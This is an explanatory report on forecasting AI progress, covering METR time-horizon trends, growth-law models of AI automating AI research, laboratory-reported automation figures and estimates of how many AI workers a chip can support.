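Fitting the trend from a later start date captures the recent speed-up but uses fewer models, and the newest of those have the least certain time horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent time-horizon estimates by up to a fifth.

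The figures in the last row come from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

### Why values above 16 hours were unreliable

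METR needed that update because the old tasks had become too easy for the models it was testing. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The set from January had 228 tasks, and only 31 took eight hours or longer. When a model solves most of those too, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results almost as well as one of 60. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable when it added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

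The uncertainty was already large below that limit. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or almost 11 months of progress even at the fastest rate in the table. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real.

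The November update adds much longer tasks, which should help, though METR has estimated how long they would take people. The update also tests judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

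### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with lasting costs, and that the human sample is small and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of this. It says a two-hour task is best understood as two hours' work for a new hire, because someone who already knows the project would usually be faster. It has also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests check it.

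In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate an 80% horizon for real research tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from ECI scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam argues that the gap is widening.

Whether the gap with benchmarks is widening depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every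 five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend, but the 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

This rough calculation uses two points per curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents have become much better at attempting long tasks but only slightly more dependable on short ones. Forecasters could reasonably use the faster trend to predict when AI can help researchers, but not when it can work unsupervised.

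### Which horizon is enough?

Forecasters can extend the trend to a date only if they know what horizon the capability requires. Forecasts based on compute have the same problem, because they depend on knowing how much compute the capability requires. At a four-month doubling time, each tenfold increase in the required horizon moves the forecast date back by about 13 months.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use time horizons to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change brings the forecast forward by about six months. Together with a shorter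 doubling time and other changes, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the same group was looking for alternatives. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. If an AI that can manage a one-month project can also manage a one-year project by planning it in stages, horizons might rise sharply at some point, and extrapolating a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart would give too late a date.

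### The track record

Cotra's newer forecasts have also been too slow. In January 2026, she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The horizon of a work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is at about her 80th percentile, though on a different set of tasks.

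*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of AI progress. It described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%.

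At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The grade is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how one combines the predictions. In February, averaging them individually instead of by category had already given 75%, with a median of 84%. The graders had also written the scenario, but they published the calculation, and most of their numerical predictions were easy to check.

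Their later model then underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up AI progress as much as METR's study of Anthropic now suggests it is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

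Panels of experts have also missed large changes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) for the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The domain experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

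Forecasts of benchmark results have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. *AI 2027* is the main exception among the forecasts discussed here. Most forecasts of wider effects are for dates that haven't arrived, so we can't assume they underestimate progress by the same amount.

### Slower forecasts

Some forecasts give late dates because they are about much harder milestones. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the survey a year earlier. The forecast for machines being able to do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

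An occupation is a collection of tasks, so these two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording had a large effect on the answers and that neither date deserves much confidence. The survey also predates reasoning models, but its definitions include physical work, so a model that writes software for a week without help could still be far from meeting them.

Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real workplace today. Marcus doubts that progress on software will carry over to general intelligence at all, and attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the current debate is over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and later dates come mainly from people who expect today's approach to fail.

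### If compute growth slows

Both methods extend trends from years in which compute grew extremely fast, and that growth is expensive. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed and renting for $2 an hour performs about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year while chips delivered 40% more compute per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run would grow 2.9-fold annually, from $1.4 billion to about $300 billion after five years.

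If compute growth fell to 1.5 times a year and algorithms still improved threefold a year, g would be 4.5 instead of 12.3. Each tenfold increase in a requirement would then add 18 months instead of 11, and the median in the earlier example would move from 3.7 years to 6.1. Algorithmic progress would probably slow as well. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, each tenfold increase would add 25 months.

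Time horizons aren't measured in compute, but their growth still depends on it. If the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, the same fall in g from 12.3 to 4.5 would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 219. The horizon would then take 3.4 years to grow from a work week to a work year, instead of 2.0.

AI progress since 2024 may have been fast partly because developers shifted compute to reinforcement learning, a change they can't repeat. Reinforcement learning already uses over half of US companies' compute, so its share can at most double again. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

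Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and research staff when they graded *AI 2027*. They warned that this could reduce progress to below 65% of the scenario's pace, not counting any speedup from AI systems that accelerate research.

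## When AI systems do AI research

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI systems could themselves speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and this workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. If progress kept accelerating in this way without any more chips or human researchers, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools that let a model act.

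A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools, but this hasn't caused runaway progress in chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to outweigh that difficulty.

### The growth law

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do. Most models of AI research use a formula that economists developed for technology in general:

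dS/dt = S^(1−b) × research effort

Here dS/dt is the speed at which software improves, and b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S takes 2^b times as much research as the one before. If b is 0, every doubling takes the same amount of research. If b is 1, each takes twice as much as the last, so a team of constant size that made the first doubling in one year would need two years for the next and four for the one after.

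Once AI systems do the research, effort depends on the software too. Suppose it grows as S^k. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × S^k

and dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(k−b). If k is larger than b, the growth rate rises as software improves. Progress therefore accelerates when k/b exceeds 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the last.

The table assumes that b is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month.

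| | k = 0.7 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.23 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 1 month | 0.6 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 30 months | 10 months | 5.8 months |

At k = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite S after 7.7 months. That can't happen, since there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, but the formula doesn't show where progress would stop. At k = 0.7, progress slows from the start, yet software improves 64-fold in the first 11 months, so even a loop that fades could be very fast for a while.

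### Estimating k/b

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated this ratio in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by comparing how fast software had improved in a field with how fast research effort had grown. When both grow steadily, S^b has to grow at the same rate as effort, so software's growth rate divided by effort's is 1/b. They assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which makes k equal to 1 and k/b equal to 1/b.

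| Field | Central estimate of k/b |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI produced all the estimates in the table except the last, which is the roughest. Algorithms for large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the estimate of 4. Image recognition is the field in the table closest to today's AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

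Eth and Davidson then adjust for two things missing from the data. Fine-tuning and better tools multiply the gains from better training, and efficiency figures don't include new capabilities at all. They think each of these could double the ratio, which gives a range of 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of compute was growing, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which compute stops growing.

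They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is reasonably likely, though they aren't confident either way. The evidence supports their uncertainty better than it supports the claim that an explosion is reasonably likely. The midpoint of their final range on a logarithmic scale is 1, exactly the threshold, and both adjustments are judgements.

When the ratio k is 0.7, Forethought calculates that each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the earlier table. The figures differ because Eth and Davidson count doublings of AI research labour, each of which takes more than one doubling of S at this value of k.

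Eth and Davidson also consider that training each new generation of models can take months. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single condition with two, and both must hold:

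- **Efficiency** is how much research a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up.
- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

Each condition has its own ratio, which must exceed 1. Efficiency on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

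The range is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency ratio and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability ratio. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulated values simply cover the range of published estimates. Whether an explosion occurs depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

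### Experiments as a bottleneck

A company could run a million automated researchers and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include this in the growth law by making research effort depend on two inputs:

dS/dt = θ × S^(1−b) × F^λ

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is the compute available for experiments.
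- L is research labour, human and AI together.
- γ is the weight of compute.
- λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
- θ is a constant.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

The table shows what happens to F if K stays the same, γ is 0.5 and labour grows enormously.

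| σ | F with 100 times the labour | F with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98× | 2.00× |
| 1 | 10× | 100× |
| 2 | 30× | 2,550× |

If σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double the research effort. In the simpler growth law, k eventually falls to zero whenever σ is below 1. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find (a negative b), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, k equals λ, and an explosion is possible.

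Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. Their 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so the relevant quantity is research compute divided by training compute. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

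The same data therefore imply that an explosion is possible or almost impossible, depending on which kind of experiment researchers need, which the data can't settle. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which particularly weakens the second estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may use different definitions of research, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about research compute.

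Eth and Davidson think researchers could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result is clear, or work on tools and prompts, which take little compute.

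Whitfill and Wu answer the point about efficiency by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but also let the same compute train a better leading model. If experiments have to be nearly as large as that model to be informative, the same chips can run no more of them than before.

Algorithms may also need more training compute before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

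capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, and after that only more compute helps. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past improvements in algorithms depended on scale. But researchers may have found methods that depend on scale because their compute was growing, and with a fixed supply they would have more reason to look for methods that don't.

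### Three models of the feedback

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric takeoff model was an early attempt to combine these parts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson took the compute requirement for human-level AI from brain-based estimates like Cotra's. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each automated task speeds up research, so the remaining tasks are automated sooner.

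With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and updated settings give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model uses no measurements of what AI systems can do, and he didn't intend it to accurately describe what happens after full automation.

The AI Futures Project's model starts from such measurements. It has 33 parameters and three stages:

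1. AI systems automate coding. The model extends METR's time horizons to estimate when this happens, allowing for changes in compute, staff and the speed of research.
2. They acquire research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher.
3. They improve themselves without human researchers, until they approach the limits of intelligence.

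Taste matters because coding helps less and less once the project runs short of compute for experiments, and an AI with better taste gets more from each experiment. With the median settings from December 2025, better taste alone isn't enough to make research accelerate, since each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last (a k/b of about 0.8). In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

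The model does not treat data as a separate input, and it leaves out hardware research and effects on the wider economy. Its developers say that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses, and that they trust its predictions of when automation will arrive more than its predictions of what will follow. Their forecast dates have shifted considerably since then, as the 2026 updates show.

METR's Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures model too sensitive to one of those settings. Whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons:

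dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−b)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so they do twice as much research at f = 50% and a hundred times as much at 99%. E is the effective compute at which f reaches 50%, and v sets how quickly f rises from there. The exponents α and ζ are the weights of labour and compute.

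In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, though another passage of the same note gives mid-2032. Steady growth would be enough to reach that level, without an explosion in AI progress. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, AI could do about 38% of the tasks in January 2026. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, with software contributing a factor of 5 and chips a factor of 2.6. If that rate continued, the share of tasks AI could do would pass 99% around the end of 2031.

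Automation raises research output in this model by less than the hundredfold figure suggests, because labour has a low weight. At the midpoint of α, about 0.21, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6 (100^0.21). Growth in compute contributes more. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on current trends continuing, and it would be later if compute grew more slowly than Kwa assumes.

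Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never automates the last few tasks, and automated work can't make up for slow human work. He also leaves out superhuman research taste and any effect of AI on the wider economy, so the model isn't suited to predicting what happens after AI overtakes the best researchers. He describes the parameter values as educated guesses. The forecast is most sensitive to b and to the speed of automation.

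### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and had Claude models rate how far AI had automated each one. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. As Tadepalli notes, Anthropic hasn't published the list of tasks or the rating for each, so outsiders can't check the total.

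Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In a METR survey of technical workers, the estimates were 1.4 to 2 times.
- The lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview's choice was better than the human researcher's 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.
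- The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. Lines of code and spending on coding models are inputs, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers, AI tools slowed them down. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant of the four figures to an explosion, since it tests something like taste, but making a better choice at one point in a project requires much less than running the project.

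Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is compatible with large gains for individual researchers, because with α at 0.21 in METR's formula, making every researcher four times as productive would raise research output by only a third. Doubling output through labour alone would require making them 27 times as productive. But METR's later study of Anthropic suggested more acceleration than the AI Futures forecasters expected, so the effect may be growing quickly.

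### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test the loop with data on today's models. They break it into three steps and multiply the strengths:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If the product of these elasticities exceeds 1, a small improvement in algorithms leads to a larger one in the next round.

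The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithms have improved about threefold a year while staff and experimental compute have also grown about threefold. It uses 6.5 for the last step, which is the number of ECI points a model gains when the natural logarithm of its effective compute rises by 1. With these values, progress sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

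They compare this threshold with Anthropic's reported fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. The product of the three steps is then about 0.56, so the loop adds to progress but would fade without more compute or people.

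The value of 6.5 comes from comparing different models, which probably exaggerates the effect of compute. The estimate from the LLaMA families is only about 4. But the same data imply that algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, which raises the return to research from 1 to about 1.6. These changes cancel out, so the threshold stays near 15%.

The 9% is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on engineers' tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole. Both points suggest the loop is weaker than estimated. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and an extra ECI point probably adds more to research now than it did at the start. The estimate is good evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining over that period, but weak evidence about 2027.

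A stronger loop could also be short-lived. Suppose two algorithms each account for half the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that half entirely, the run would still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short growth spurts because AI is likely to be better at improving code whose speed a computer can check than at inventing new designs. They also think AI progress may accelerate on these narrow tasks well before it does in areas where nobody can check results quickly.

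### Two laboratories with a fixed compute ratio

Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's claim that a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. The growth law shows under what conditions this would be true.

Suppose two laboratories start with the same software and learn nothing from each other, but one, the leader, always has twice as much compute as the other, the follower. Each one's research effort is (compute × software)^k, and b is 1. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader at 1/2^k of the speed. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's at different points.

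| Improvement in the leader's software | Advantage at k = 0.7 | Advantage at k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 32× | 2.6× | 9.4× |
| 1,000× | 3.9× | 142× |

The advantage levels off at about fivefold when k = 0.7 but keeps growing when k = 1.2. If a tenfold increase in effective compute still adds 11 to 14 ECI points, the software gap in the last row is 7 to 8 points in the slower case and 24 to 30 in the faster one. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year.

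The comparison reverses when the lead is measured in months. When its software has improved 1,000-fold, the leader is almost 12 months ahead at k = 0.7 but only a little over three months ahead at k = 1.2. A lead of three months would look small by today's standards, although the leader's software would be 142 times better. Analysts who track only months could therefore miss the most worrying situation. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that a rapid acceleration could turn small technical differences between companies or states into large differences in power.

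All this assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If it could copy each of the leader's methods after one month, the advantage at the 1,000-fold point would be at most about eightfold instead of 142-fold. But copying has usually taken several months in the past, and at k = 1.2 the whole 1,000-fold improvement takes less than six months. A leader that saw progress accelerating would also have a strong reason to keep its methods secret, and could use its best models internally without releasing anything for rivals to distil.

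The compute bottleneck would make the outcome much less dramatic. If σ is below 1 and experiments limit research, k falls towards zero. With b at 1, twice the compute then gives at most a twofold advantage in software. A ceiling on what software can achieve with a given set of chips would also let the follower catch up eventually, because the leader would reach that ceiling first and slow down. The effect on power would then depend on what the leader did with its advantage before the follower caught up.

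## From compute to AI labour and economic output

A company with a capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and its customers can pay to have those copies do work they would otherwise pay people to do. Economic models of AI therefore convert inference compute into a number of workers, and then convert workers into output. The first conversion is a single division, but more realistic assumptions can change the estimated number of workers more than thirtyfold.

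### Workers per chip

The basic formula is

AI workers = inference compute ÷ compute needed per worker

An H100 running at about 30% of its peak 16-bit speed performs 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each one. If replacing one person takes 10 tokens a second, it requires 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so one H100 could replace 150 people. The 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 could then do the work of 2.4 billion people, about two-thirds of the world's workers.

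AI clearly did not do this. One problem is that the 10 tokens a second is a guess. If a reasoning model needed 100 tokens a second to keep up with a person, the estimate would fall from 150 to 15.

Memory is a bigger problem. At one byte per parameter, this model takes up 100 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80, so it has to be spread over several chips. Each agent also needs memory for its context, which is everything it has read and written so far. The chips store intermediate results for every token in the context to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test based on real coding sessions, contexts grow past 100,000 tokens.

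If these stored results take 100 kilobytes per token, which is plausible for a model of this size, a context of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, of which 540 are free once the model is loaded. That is enough for 54 agents, or about 7 per chip. Operators can fit somewhat more, because an agent waiting for a program to finish doesn't need its context in the fastest memory. According to SemiAnalysis, they move stored contexts to slower and cheaper memory, though doing this efficiently is hard.

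Many of those agents would also fail at their tasks. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best score of 2.5% when the index was released. At 15.8%, the 7 agents on each chip do about as much acceptable work as 1.1 people, and someone still has to check which results are acceptable.

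But the formula leaves out AI workers' large advantage in working hours. A chip can run 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40.

| What the calculation includes | Workers per H100 |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 150 |
| Memory for contexts of 100,000 tokens | 7 |
| Only projects a client would accept | 1.1 |
| Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 | 4.5 |

At 4.5 workers per chip, the world total falls from 2.4 billion to 72 million, and reaching even that would require using every chip only for this work. But the figure may be too low, because success rates on office work could be much higher than on freelance video and design, and models often finish a task several times faster than a person would.

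### Measuring the capacity to run agents

Because memory matters so much, peak FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to correct this. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade press report, the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the size and speed of the chip's memory, its connections to other chips and its support for low-precision arithmetic.

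By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a chip from its recent Blackwell generation, has eight times the capacity of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The two chips differ much less in peak 8-bit speed. This explains most of the gap that Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found between growth in the capacity to run agents, which was 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and growth in 8-bit compute, which was only 2.6-fold. Uncertainty about chip sales gives the 4.6-fold estimate a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1.

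Blackwell chips provided 50% of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity to run agents. Each unit of compute on a Blackwell chip could therefore support about 2.7 times as many agents as a unit on the other chips. A company or country with mostly older chips has a smaller share of potential AI labour than of H100-equivalents.

The index measures potential work rather than work done. When researchers checked it by running the model Kimi K3 on GB300s, they got about half the predicted throughput. Growth in capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next upgrade, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should increase capacity per chip only about 2.2-fold. Artificial Analysis measures capacity more directly, by testing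 how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt without becoming too slow for users.

### From investment to automation in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* connects the number of workers to how much more an economy would produce, using a growth model whose feedback loop has four steps.

**Investment to effective compute.** Let C be the stock of effective compute. It changes according to

dC/dt = g × C − δ × C + I × H × S

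- g is the growth rate of software efficiency, and g × C is the gain from better software on existing chips.
- δ is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete, about 30% a year.
- I is the amount invested in new chips.
- H is the computing capacity a dollar buys. An H100 that costs $30,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar.
- S is software efficiency, which starts at 1.

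Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only when someone buys it. If software became three times as efficient in a year and nobody bought any chips, effective compute would still triple. Research spending improves both hardware and software, but each gets harder to improve as it approaches a limit.

More spending can't expand compute instantly, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. The model therefore makes the cost of expansion rise more than quadratically with its speed. It also caps compute at the level where chips would use 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth, because of the heat they would release.

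**Effective compute to automated tasks.** The economy has a fixed range of tasks, from easy to hard for AI. Call the training compute at which AI can do all of them Z, and suppose that automation starts to rise G factors of ten below that. Between these two points, the share of tasks AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (1 − log₁₀(Z/C_T) / G)

Here C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run, and f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start. For example, if Z is 10³⁴ FLOP, G is 6 and f₀ is 10%, a training run of 10³¹ FLOP automates 55% of tasks, and each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. Nobody knows Z, for the same reasons that made Cotra's compute requirement so uncertain.

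Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute, up to a limit. Training a model with ten times as much compute extends what it can do as much as letting it use 10 to 100 times as much compute per task.

As in the H100 example, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on each automated task by dividing the inference compute assigned to the task by the compute one worker needs. But GATE gives each task its own compute requirement, which rises exponentially with the task's difficulty.

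**Automation to output.** Total output Y is

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

W is the total work done by people and AI, K is machines and buildings, F is land or other resources in fixed supply, and A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant. The exponents α and μ are the weights of K and F. W combines the tasks with the formula

W = (average over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

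where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. GATE allows only negative values of ρ, so that more of one task can never fully make up for a lack of another. In the default setting, people whose tasks AI takes over move at once to tasks that AI can't yet do.

In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, so as to maximise the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Growth slows in an ordinary economy because investment can add machines but not workers. GATE lets investment also add AI workers, so growth can keep accelerating as AI takes over more tasks.

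### What the simulations show

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reassessed the model three months after its release. With ρ at its default of −0.65, the world economy could grow by more than 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% required AI that could do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more.

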